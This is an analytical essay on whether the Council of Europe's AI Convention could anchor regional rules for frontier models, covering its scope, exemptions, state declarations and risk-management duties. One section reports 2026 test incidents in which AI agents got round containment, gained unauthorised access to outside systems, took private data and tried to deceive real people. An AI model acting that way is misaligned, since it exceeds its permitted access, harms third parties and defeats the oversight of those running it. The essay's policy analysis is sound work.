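# The Council of Europe's AI treaty as a model for regional rules on frontier AI

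## The Council of Europe, its AI treaty and frontier models

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. States that ratify it must keep activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As a framework convention, it sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments. The drafters had AI in general in mind, but the most capable models, usually known as frontier models, raise problems of their own. The Convention is a natural first place to look for a way to set common rules for them.

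The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and is based in Strasbourg. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights oversees how states apply the convention, and its judgments bind the states concerned. Older documents list 47 members because they predate Russia's exclusion in 2022, six months before Russia also ceased to be a party to the convention (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, takes the decisions on treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly, with 306 members appointed by national parliaments, debates treaties and advises on them.

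People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union, partly because the EU has an institution called the European Council. The Council of Europe publishes a glossary to keep the two sets of bodies apart. All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe. According to Natural Resources Canada's *Council of Europe (CoE)*, it admits any European state that accepts the rule of law and guarantees human rights to everyone under its jurisdiction. Today's EU members all met this condition before they entered the EU. The Council of Europe's *Member States* lists Croatia as joining in 1996, for instance, 17 years before it joined the EU. Council of Europe treaties can also bind the other 19 member states, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Switzerland, which EU law cannot bind.

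The Council of Europe has a wider reach than the EU but weaker legal power. The EU can pass a law that takes effect in all its member states at once. Polakiewicz, who worked in the Council of Europe's legal department, explained in *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe* (1999) that the organisation has no such legislative power. He reports that European law from Strasbourg will never flow like European Community law, which an English judge once compared to an incoming tide that runs up the rivers. The Council of Europe's treaties bind only the states that sign and ratify them.

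### From a mandate to a binding treaty

A treaty begins with a proposal, which may come from the Committee of Ministers, the Assembly, a conference of specialised ministers or one of the organisation's standing committees. If the Committee of Ministers approves the proposal, it gives a committee of government-appointed experts a mandate with written terms of reference. At the United Nations, states usually send negotiators with full powers to a diplomatic conference. Council of Europe experts also take instructions from their governments, but they answer to the Committee of Ministers as well, which Polakiewicz thinks gives them some freedom to work towards a collective text. The committees rarely vote and look for unanimity, because a draft forced through by a majority would attract few ratifications. Observers, including non-member states, may speak with the chair's permission but cannot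 vote.

The finished draft goes to the Committee of Ministers, which normally asks the Assembly for an opinion before adopting the text. Adoption takes two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members entitled to sit, which today means at least 24 states. Since 1993 the same majority has been enough to open a treaty for signature. Before that, a single government could block the opening, and a draft convention on underwater cultural heritage, ready in 1985, was never opened for signature because of difficulties between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean. The expert committee usually also writes an explanatory report, which lawyers use to help interpret the treaty, though only the states bound by the treaty can interpret it with authority.

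The next step is signature. A state that signs the treaty announces that it intends to join but takes on no duty to implement it. That duty comes with ratification, by which the state formally consents to be bound, and a government that voted for the text in the Committee of Ministers remains free never to ratify it. Each treaty sets how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Convention needs five, at least three of them from member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020) illustrates that, under this formula, a ratification deposited on any day in January leads to entry into force on 1 May.

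The procedure can be fast or very slow. Within two weeks of the crowd disaster at the Heysel football stadium in Brussels on 29 May 1985, the sports ministers asked for a convention on spectator violence. The Committee of Ministers adopted one in July, and it was in force by 1 November. A later convention, against the manipulation of sports competitions, went through the same stages but took five years to enter into force, from its opening for signature in September 2014 to September 2019. Polakiewicz attributes such differences to the difficulty of the problem and the political will of the member states, which suggests that the procedure itself would not stop governments from acting fast on frontier AI if they wanted to.

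### How the Convention came about

The Convention grew out of the work of CAHAI, an ad hoc committee on artificial intelligence. At its last meeting, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, the committee adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), which set the later treaty's general shape. The committee recommended one binding treaty covering AI across all sectors, with more detailed instruments for particular fields where states needed them. It wanted countries outside Europe to be able to join, and cited as precedents the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which then had 66 Parties, and the organisation's data protection convention, which had 55. It advised against detailed technical parameters and wanted the treaty to establish "certain basic principles and norms" for how public bodies and companies develop and use AI.

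The Committee of Ministers then instructed a successor committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draft a framework convention. Negotiations began in the spring of 2022. All 46 member states took part, as did the European Union, represented by the European Commission, and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay from the Americas, along with Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists these states and also counts 68 representatives of civil society and industry who followed the talks as observers. China did not take part. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations by a Berlin policy institute, the Commission and the United States dominated the discussions, and agreement required compromises over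 private companies and national security.

The negotiators took into account the code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed in October 2023 for developers of advanced AI systems. They also drew on the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park a few days later, but they did not build the treaty around frontier AI. Their definition of an AI system comes from the OECD and covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It can include a program that scores loan applications as well as the largest language model. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty is meant to regulate what people and institutions do with AI at each stage of a system's life, where this could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, rather than AI technologies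 "as such".

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. The Council of Europe opened it for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius and announced ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union. Ratifications have come more slowly. The EU deposited its own on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) recognises that states may supplement the Convention with "further instruments to address specific issues". This matters for frontier models because it shows that the drafters did not intend the Convention to be the final set of rules.

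### Frontier models and the countries that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and newer models soon overtake it. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can build many different products on a single general-purpose model.

The group of models at the frontier keeps changing, which is awkward for legislators, who need a threshold that a company can check in advance. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can build on) whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's, to presume that a model carries systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks specific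 to the most capable general-purpose models. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training is finished.

As of late 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the rules of jurisdictions that carry weight in AI policy but host no frontier developer. To identify frontier developers, they applied California's threshold to published estimates of training compute as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada were the borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but below the threshold. The sample also includes Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.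 So the states that a Council of Europe treaty can most easily bind are mostly buyers and users of frontier models. The United States has signed the Convention, but signing does not oblige it to carry out the treaty's duties. China took no part in drafting the treaty.

### What a shared safety standard would have to contain

The case for rules aimed at the model itself, on top of rules for its uses, rests on where the dangerous abilities come from. Training largely fixes what a model can do, and every product built on it inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues name help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A regulator who looks only at one application, say a customer service assistant, would have little chance of seeing any of these. The four areas of rules that they compare across jurisdictions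 are risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with monitoring for breaches, and incident reporting. Spelled out as duties that a group of states could share, they come to six elements:

1. A definition of the models covered. It may rest on training compute, on measured capability, on designation by an authority, or on a mix of these. Without a common definition, two states could ratify the same duty and apply it to different models.
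2. Risk assessment by the developer, at the level of society as well as the single user. It has to cover loss of control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, and help with weapons of mass destruction.
3. Testing before release and before internal use. Waiting for the release date is too late for some risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.
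4. Incident reporting to an authority, with a threshold for what counts as serious. The OECD's threshold includes death or serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A stricter standard would add near misses, which neither California's law nor the EU's makes developers report.
5. Independent checking, so that the public does not depend on a developer's account of its own model. Outside evaluators need access to the model, and somebody has to decide what they measure.
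6. Power to stop a release. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability and can only publish a report has no means of preventing the harm, and Schwab and colleagues found that states had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings.

Countries are already working on much of this list, but seldom through binding rules. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for a harmful use before they can act.

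The best reason to take the Strasbourg route seriously is that a treaty could add binding force. Some reasons for doubt lie in the Convention's design. CAHAI recommended principles and warned against technical detail, while a frontier standard needs thresholds, test methods and deadlines. Other reasons concern power. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, holds that international instruments cannot bind a United States government that regards control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. He also holds that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues give such countries a larger role but concede that, acting individually, they are in no position to write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories. A regional organisation lets them act together. It remains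 to be asked whether this treaty, or one built like it, could bind the states of a region to all six elements, and whether the developers would then have to comply.

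## Which frontier AI activities the treaty covers

Article 3 of the Convention limits its broad scope (Council of Europe, 2024). States have different duties for public bodies than for private companies, and they may exclude national security. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems. How much of a frontier developer's work it covers depends on how these clauses combine.

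Articles 2 and 3 refer to AI systems, not models. That distinction matters a great deal in the EU's AI Act but probably makes little difference here. The explanatory report lists eight examples of lifecycle activities, and one of them, system development, includes model building and fine-tuning. Training a frontier model is therefore a lifecycle activity. But neither article sets a threshold of computing power or capability, so the treaty has no separate category for frontier models. Parties may make the definition of an AI system more precise in national law as long as they do not narrow it, but nothing ensures that their definitions would match.

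### Public bodies and their contractors

Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to what its public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do with it on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body at any level, from a town council to a supranational organisation, and any private person who exercises official powers. A company that provides a public service under contract acts on an authority's behalf.

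*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this clause to the general law of state responsibility. A state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, and for anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a public authority delegates a task to a company that uses AI, the authority remains responsible. Stoyanova adds that the treaty and the explanatory report use several different phrases for this relationship, which leaves some doubt about its limits.

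Suppose an immigration office hires a firm to sort asylum claims with a frontier model. Article 3(1)(a) covers the office and the firm for this work. On a natural reading, it does not cover the model's training, because the developer trained the model earlier for general sale and was not acting for the office. The office could still write conditions into the contract, such as access to the developer's test results. Whether a large developer would accept them depends on how much it wants the sale.

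### What a state owes for private companies

Frontier developers mostly train models on their own behalf, so their training falls under Article 3(1)(b). This clause requires each Party, not the companies themselves, to "address risks and impacts" that arise from private AI activities. A Party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it intends to do so. It may either apply Chapters II to VI (which contain the treaty's principles, remedies and risk-assessment duties) to private actors or take "other appropriate measures".

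The minimum for these other measures is low. According to the explanatory report, they need not include new legislation, and the Council of Europe accepts "administrative and voluntary measures". A government that had negotiated safety pledges with its frontier developers could argue that it had met its duty. The duty is still binding, so a Party that did nothing would be in breach. The drafters expected states that start with looser measures to develop them over time, but Parties may amend their declarations whenever they like, and the text does not stop them from adopting looser measures later.

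Stoyanova finds the difference between applying Chapters II to VI to companies and taking other measures hard to define. The two options are hard to tell apart in legal form, because even a state that applies the chapters may do so through "legislative, administrative or other measures", and the explanatory report allows non-binding guidance under either option. They differ more in coverage. A state that applies the chapters needs some measure for every duty in them, while a state that takes other measures can choose which risks to tackle and how.

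A Party also may not use Article 3(1)(b) to cut back its existing human rights obligations. The European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors, so a member state that relied on voluntary pledges alone might breach the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States is not a party to that convention.

### Three declarations, three different duties

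Only three of the 21 signatories have filed a declaration on private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway filed its declaration when it signed in September 2024, undertaking to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. The declaration does not limit this commitment to particular activities or name a law. Norway would have to find or pass rules that cover the whole AI lifecycle, including development.

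Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b) almost exactly, without specifying the measures. The drafters introduced these declarations for legal certainty and transparency, but neither a frontier developer nor the other Parties could tell from Ukraine's whether to expect a statute, a code of conduct or a request for information.

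The EU filed its declaration with its ratification in May 2026. It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act, supported by other EU law. This is the only one of the three declarations that cites specific, enforceable rules. It is narrower than Norway's in one respect, because it covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU but doesn't mention development. A company that trained a frontier model in the EU but never offered or used it there would arguably fall outside the EU's declaration, while Norway's wording would cover a company that did the same in Norway.

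So the same model could fall under detailed legislation in the EU, a promise of full coverage in Norway and an unspecified measure in Ukraine. The Norwegian and Ukrainian declarations are statements of intent for now, because neither country has ratified the treaty. Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed without a declaration and can wait until they ratify to make one.

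### How companies came to have a separate clause

The first drafts covered AI activities by public and private actors alike. The draft that the negotiating committee published in June 2022 also had separate terms for AI providers and AI users. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft dropped both the equal coverage and the separate terms. The debate then turned to how far states had to extend the treaty to companies. A draft from December 2023 still included an option to cover both sectors equally, alongside weaker alternatives.

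GPPi reconstructed the dispute from interviews. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let a state opt out. The United States wanted companies excluded unless a state opted in. It made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI and for companies working for public agencies. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so the American negotiators had little domestic law to build on. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the United States.

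*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, attributes the EU's eventual concession to the risk that the United States would leave the talks. The official record cannot confirm or refute this because the committee keeps individual states' positions confidential.

GPPi describes the outcome as a win for the opt-in model, with the compulsory declaration as a consolation for the Commission. This is fair as an account of the politics but slightly understates the legal result, since a state that does not opt in must still address private-sector risks in some way. The companies were relaxed about the outcome. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that sent representatives, and private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. American firms did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them.

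The Parliamentary Assembly was much less satisfied. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" because private firms develop and deploy many AI systems. She also objected that states, companies and individuals could not predict what the treaty would require. The final wording had emerged at the end of the talks, in a drafting group open only to potential Parties, and the full committee had no time for a meaningful debate. She thought it unrealistic to reopen the bargain, so she proposed no amendment on this point. In her draft opinion, she instead called on all member states to choose full application when they ratified.

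The reply to this objection is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Ævarsdóttir largely accepted this and regarded flexible wording as a concession needed for states with different legal traditions to join. Many EU governments agreed, which carried little risk for them because the AI Act would bind their own companies whatever the treaty said. In a letter to the US Secretary of State, civil society groups argued that a country whose domestic law stood in the way could take an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards. An opt-out clause would have allowed this, and Ævarsdóttir would have accepted one with strict conditions.

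Negotiators weakened the clause on companies mainly to keep the United States, which has the most important developers, in the negotiations. This concession has achieved little for frontier models so far. The United States had not ratified the treaty as of late October 2026, and if it did, it could choose voluntary measures.

### National security and defence

The two main negotiators, the United States and the European Commission, swapped positions on national security. According to GPPi, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission could not agree because the EU's governments had given it no mandate to negotiate on national security. In the parallel talks on the AI Act, those governments had insisted that national security was a matter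 for each of them alone.

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, though it may choose to. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions, a condition that civil society groups had fought for. The treaty normally covers police work, and it covers the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But the exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency.

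Ævarsdóttir proposed a stricter text, under which a Party could have restricted the treaty only where an activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. This would have given critics a standard to hold governments to. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention without this change.

Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence, without conditions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which has kept defence out of the organisation's work since 1949. Any later Council of Europe treaty on frontier AI would face the same limit. Other international law still applies to military AI.

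The security exemption matters more for frontier models than for most AI because the dangers that set these models apart include helping people build weapons and carry out offensive hacking. Whether the exemption applies depends on the purpose of an activity, not on how dangerous the model is. A company that checks whether its model could help someone make a pathogen is doing ordinary safety work, even though the subject interests the security services. A state institute that runs the same check to inform its government about threats could more plausibly claim the exemption. A government could therefore take some of its most relevant testing of frontier models out of the treaty.

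### Research before release

Under Article 3(3), the Convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities are carried out in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The principle of safe innovation in Article 13 applies in any case, as does the provision on exchanging information between Parties about risks that arise in research.

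Civil society groups had asked for firm duties from the design stage onwards. Governments feared that these would hold back innovation and, GPPi reports, argued that the treaty should concentrate on use and deployment, where they said the risks to rights arise. The dispute was minor at the time, but it may be the most important one for frontier models, because a developer can hold a highly capable model for months before release, or never release it.

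The explanatory report softens the exemption for systems that become available for use, which should in principle comply with the Convention "including in regard to their design and development". Once a system is available, a Party could examine how the developer trained and tested it. This does not extend to a model that stays inside the company.

### One model from training to sale

To see how the clauses fit together, suppose the Convention is in force, Norway has ratified it, and a company there trains a frontier model.

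During training, the company collects data and builds the model. Both are lifecycle activities, but they are also research on an unreleased system, so the Convention does not yet apply. A possible exception is training data that includes personal information the company has no right to use, because this puts people's privacy at risk immediately. But it is unclear whether data collection counts as a "similar activity" to testing.

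The exemption also covers testing, as long as the tests cannot affect anyone outside the company. A test in which a model answers written chemistry questions on an isolated computer is clearly exempt. If the company connects the model to the internet and tells it to find weaknesses in computer networks, the company will struggle to show that the test has no potential to interfere with anyone's rights.

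The treaty is least clear about what happens when the company then gives the finished model to its own staff, because neither Article 3 nor the explanatory report's commentary on it explains what "made available for use" means. Giving a model to several thousand employees could count. But the explanatory report lists supply as a separate stage from deployment, which might suggest that a system becomes available only when the developer passes it to somebody else. On that reading, whether the Convention applies depends on what the staff use the model for. It applies if they use the model to screen job applicants, because that isn't research. The exemption probably still holds if they use it to help design the next model, although many people who study loss of control worry about this kind of internal use.

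The exemption ends when the company releases the model to the public. Norway must then apply Chapters II to VI to the company, and the treaty also covers the earlier design and training. If the company were in Ukraine, and Ukraine were a Party under its present declaration, the government could respond with a voluntary code instead. In either country, a public hospital that adopts the model comes under Article 3(1)(a).

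Finally, the company sells the model to a defence ministry, which uses it to plan operations. The Convention does not cover that use, but it still covers the version on public sale, because having a military customer does not make the whole product a matter of national defence. If the company builds a special version for the ministry alone, the treaty never applies to that version.

### When tests reached real systems

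Governments had defended the research exemption by arguing that risks arise when AI is used. The 2026 incidents in which agents acted on real outside systems during testing weaken that argument. The Convention was not in force at the time, but the incidents are a good test of its wording.

In the first case, a public authority, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with several models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' unsanctioned actions included attempts to deceive real people. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

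OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got round controls meant to cut them off from the internet during tests in July. The agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

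That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them largely to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. One of the three models involved was again a research prototype the company did not plan to release.

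An agent that takes private data from a stranger's server, or tries to trick a stranger into running harmful code, can plausibly interfere with that person's privacy. It is less clear whether the tests were "undertaken in such a way" that they had this potential. If only the facts count, all three organisations would lose the exemption, because a route to the outside existed in each case. If the tester's knowledge matters, AISI would still lose it, because it had opened the connection itself. Anthropic could argue that it believed the environment was closed, and OpenAI could argue that it had put controls in place. OpenAI's argument would be less convincing for July, because one of its teams had already seen agents reach the internet in late May.

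The factual reading protects outsiders better and fits the words of Article 3(3) more naturally, but it creates a problem for prevention. A developer that wrongly believes its tests are sealed will also believe that it is exempt, so it will see no reason to carry out the risk assessment that might have revealed the mistake. It would then learn that the treaty's duties applied only after containment had failed.

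Some incidents also happened outside formal tests. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. A clause that lifts the exemption for "testing or similar activities" can probably be read to cover training runs in which agents act on outside systems. Everyday work inside a company fits the clause less easily, and the treaty would cover such work only if it did not count as research.

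Even without the exemption, the three organisations would have faced different rules. AISI is a public authority, so the United Kingdom, as a Party, would have had to apply the Convention to AISI's tests unless it invoked national security. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so the rules for them would have depended on the declaration of the state concerned. Under a declaration like Ukraine's, a government could try to meet its duty by encouraging developers to publish accounts of their incidents, which both companies did.

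## What the treaty requires states to do about AI risk

Articles 4 to 16 of the Convention set out what a Party must do about AI activities within the treaty's scope. They contain general duties on human rights and democracy, a set of principles, remedies for human rights violations, and a framework for managing risk. That framework, in Article 16, is the treaty's closest equivalent to a safety rule for frontier models, but each government decides how much of it applies to developers.

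### Who owes the duties

None of these articles addresses developers directly. Most of the duties they place on each Party are to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state may pass new laws or keep applying existing ones, and either may be enough. The laws need not mention AI. A government can rely, for instance, on general rules against discrimination, or on court decisions, circulars and industry agreements that support self-regulation.

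The drafters wanted the treaty to help states apply their existing human rights obligations to the problems AI raises, and it creates no new human rights. The drafters treat those obligations as duties of result, so governments may choose their methods as long as the outcome complies.

According to the explanatory report, each Party should first assess the risks in a given context and then decide whether its current measures address them, rather than assume that its existing law is adequate. Suppose a country has a criminal law against making biological weapons but no rules on testing AI models. Its government would have to consider whether that law still protects people once a model can guide an amateur through making one. If it concluded that the law did, the other Parties would find it hard to prove a breach of the treaty.

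The duties also vary in strength. Articles 8, 9 and 11 require measures "to ensure" a result, while Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. Under Article 12 a Party must "promote" reliability. Article 13 only calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI. The treaty sets no thresholds or deadlines for these duties, so much of what a Party must do depends on the verb in each article.

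### Article 16 step by step

Under Article 16(1), each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state that made developers write risk reports but never required them to act on the findings would not comply.

Article 16(2) requires these measures to take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable its effects could be. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake. They must include monitoring and documentation, and apply repeatedly throughout the system's life. The Council of Europe's explanatory report calls the assessment at the start only a first step, because both the system and its surroundings change. Repeated assessment suits frontier models, since developers often give a released model new tools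 or train it further.

The measures must also require testing, "where appropriate", before a system is made available for first use and when someone significantly modifies it. The treaty does not specify the tests, who should run them or what result should prevent a release. It does not define a significant modification either, although a state could reasonably decide that giving a chatbot the ability to run code on other computers counts as one. "First use" is as unclear as "made available for use" in Article 3, so a developer could argue that it does not yet have to test a model that only its own staff use.

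Governments can also choose who carries out the assessment. Under the explanatory report, a state may classify systems by risk itself, require companies to assess their own systems, or require company assessments only for certain categories. One country could create a category for frontier models and require demanding tests for them. Another could define its categories by sector, such as credit or recruitment, and a general-purpose model might fall into none of them. The drafters wanted a uniform approach to assessing risk but also thought each state best placed to make its own regulatory choices, and these aims conflict if the goal is a common standard.

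Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state itself judges which uses are incompatible, and it must consider a ban but does not have to impose one. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and recommends regular reviews, so that a government can lift a ban once the risk has fallen. A state could use this procedure to ban real-time face recognition in public places. The procedure is much less useful against a dangerous model that has no particular use yet, though Article 22 leaves states free to adopt stricter laws.

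### HUDERIA, the optional assessment method

The Council of Europe has also produced a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as HUDERIA. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal for CAHAI. The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025. That June the organisation launched a HUDERIA Academy and Platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. In February 2026 the ministers approved a first set of detailed working materials. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines these with the methodology, which has four elements:

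1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system's purpose, setting and data, looks for risk factors and works out whom the system could harm. It also answers "zero questions" about whether anyone should build the system at all. If the risks are insignificant, the process can stop here.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect, especially those with little influence over its design.
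3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each possible harm, the team estimates how serious it would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it. If harm has already happened, the team looks at restoring people's earlier situation or, as a last resort, compensating them.

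The team then repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change. Users may reorder the elements or use only some of them.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Convention. According to the 2026 materials, it is "not a means for implementing" the treaty and sets no minimum standards. A state would not breach the treaty by ignoring HUDERIA, and would still have to show that it met Article 16 even if all its developers used it. When the combined edition came out in April 2026, the guidance on roles and responsibilities and the detailed materials on stakeholder engagement were still to come.

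Some of the new risk factors apply to frontier models. They include opportunities for malicious actors, a lack of independent evaluation, a high level of autonomy, and techniques that are hard to predict or verify, such as large language models. Another is the potential for repurposing, which covers dual use and "capability escalation". The example given is a face recognition system built to confirm people's identity and later used against petty criminals at a concert venue. A frontier developer could start from these factors but would have to supply its own thresholds and test methods.

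A team might use HUDERIA to assess the risk that a model helps someone release a pathogen. The harm would be extremely serious, could affect millions of people and would be irreversible for those who died. The probability is much harder to estimate, because the method relies on data, expert judgement and knowledge of the context, and nobody has a record of comparable events. Two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about whether to release the model, and HUDERIA has no rule for choosing between them.

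### Transparency, accountability and remedies

Article 8 requires states to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, tailored to the context and the risks, including by labelling or otherwise identifying AI-generated content. The Council of Europe's explanatory report suggests measures that would be useful for frontier models, such as records of training methods, audits and continuous monitoring of capabilities as they develop. But states must balance openness against interests such as trade secrets and national security, and a frontier developer that wanted to keep its test results private would probably cite both.

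Under Article 9, states must ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They can do this through civil liability, criminal law or administrative procedures. The drafters wanted to be able to trace actions and decisions to particular people or organisations. This is difficult when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a customer misuses the product. The treaty does not divide responsibility among the three.

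Article 14 covers remedies. For AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, states must have measures to document relevant information, provide it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, share it with the people affected. Those people must be able to contest decisions and complain to an authority. These remedies work well for someone who has lost a welfare benefit because of an AI system's recommendation, but they offer little protection against a catastrophe, because they come after the harm and many victims would not be alive to seek them.

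The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control in its commentary on Article 15, which covers procedural safeguards. The commentary recommends human oversight of systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights and, where appropriate, built-in constraints that the systems cannot override. A developer could apply the same idea to an agent that writes code inside a laboratory, but the commentary does not discuss that case.

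### From safety to reliability

The negotiations started with a stronger safety principle than they ended with. Article 11 ("Safety, security and robustness") of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) would have obliged each Party to ensure that adequate requirements were in place for safety, security, robustness, performance, data quality and cybersecurity. The committee's chair had proposed this text and the committee had not yet discussed it, so it does not prove that governments had accepted the duty.

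By the December 2023 draft, the title had become "Reliability and trust", and the wording was in brackets because the negotiators had not settled it. One version kept the duty to ensure adequate safety requirements. The other would have required states to promote reliability, safety, validity and trust through measures that "could include" such requirements.

The final Article 12 follows the weaker version and weakens it further. A Party must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These could include requirements for adequate quality and security throughout the lifecycle. The article drops the words "safety" and "robustness", along with the duty to have any requirements in place. Reliability is different from safety, since a model that consistently gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is reliable in the ordinary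 sense but unsafe.

The explanatory report still lists safety among the aspects of reliability that states should address. It adds that developers should make their systems "secure and safe by design" and treat safety as a core requirement. This would help a government defend a strict safety law as a way of carrying out Article 12. It would be less useful for accusing another government of breaking the treaty, because the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

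Several other provisions that could have mattered for frontier models became weaker or disappeared:

- **Supervised testing.** The July draft said that each Party "shall provide for" a controlled environment when systems are tested for research and innovation. Under the final Article 13, Parties are only called upon to enable such environments.
- **Publication.** Both drafts would have made states require developers, where appropriate, to publish information about their efforts to manage risk. The final Article 16 requires documentation, and the explanatory report mentions public reporting of harm as an option.
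- **Whistleblowers.** The December draft had a bracketed article on protecting them. The explanatory report now describes this as one option in some cases, although employees may be the only people able to warn outsiders about an unreleased model.
- **Health.** The December draft included a duty to preserve health in the context of AI activities, and only the words about the environment were still in brackets. In the final treaty, health appears in the preamble.
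- **Bans.** Both drafts required states to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on certain uses. The final text requires them only to assess the need.

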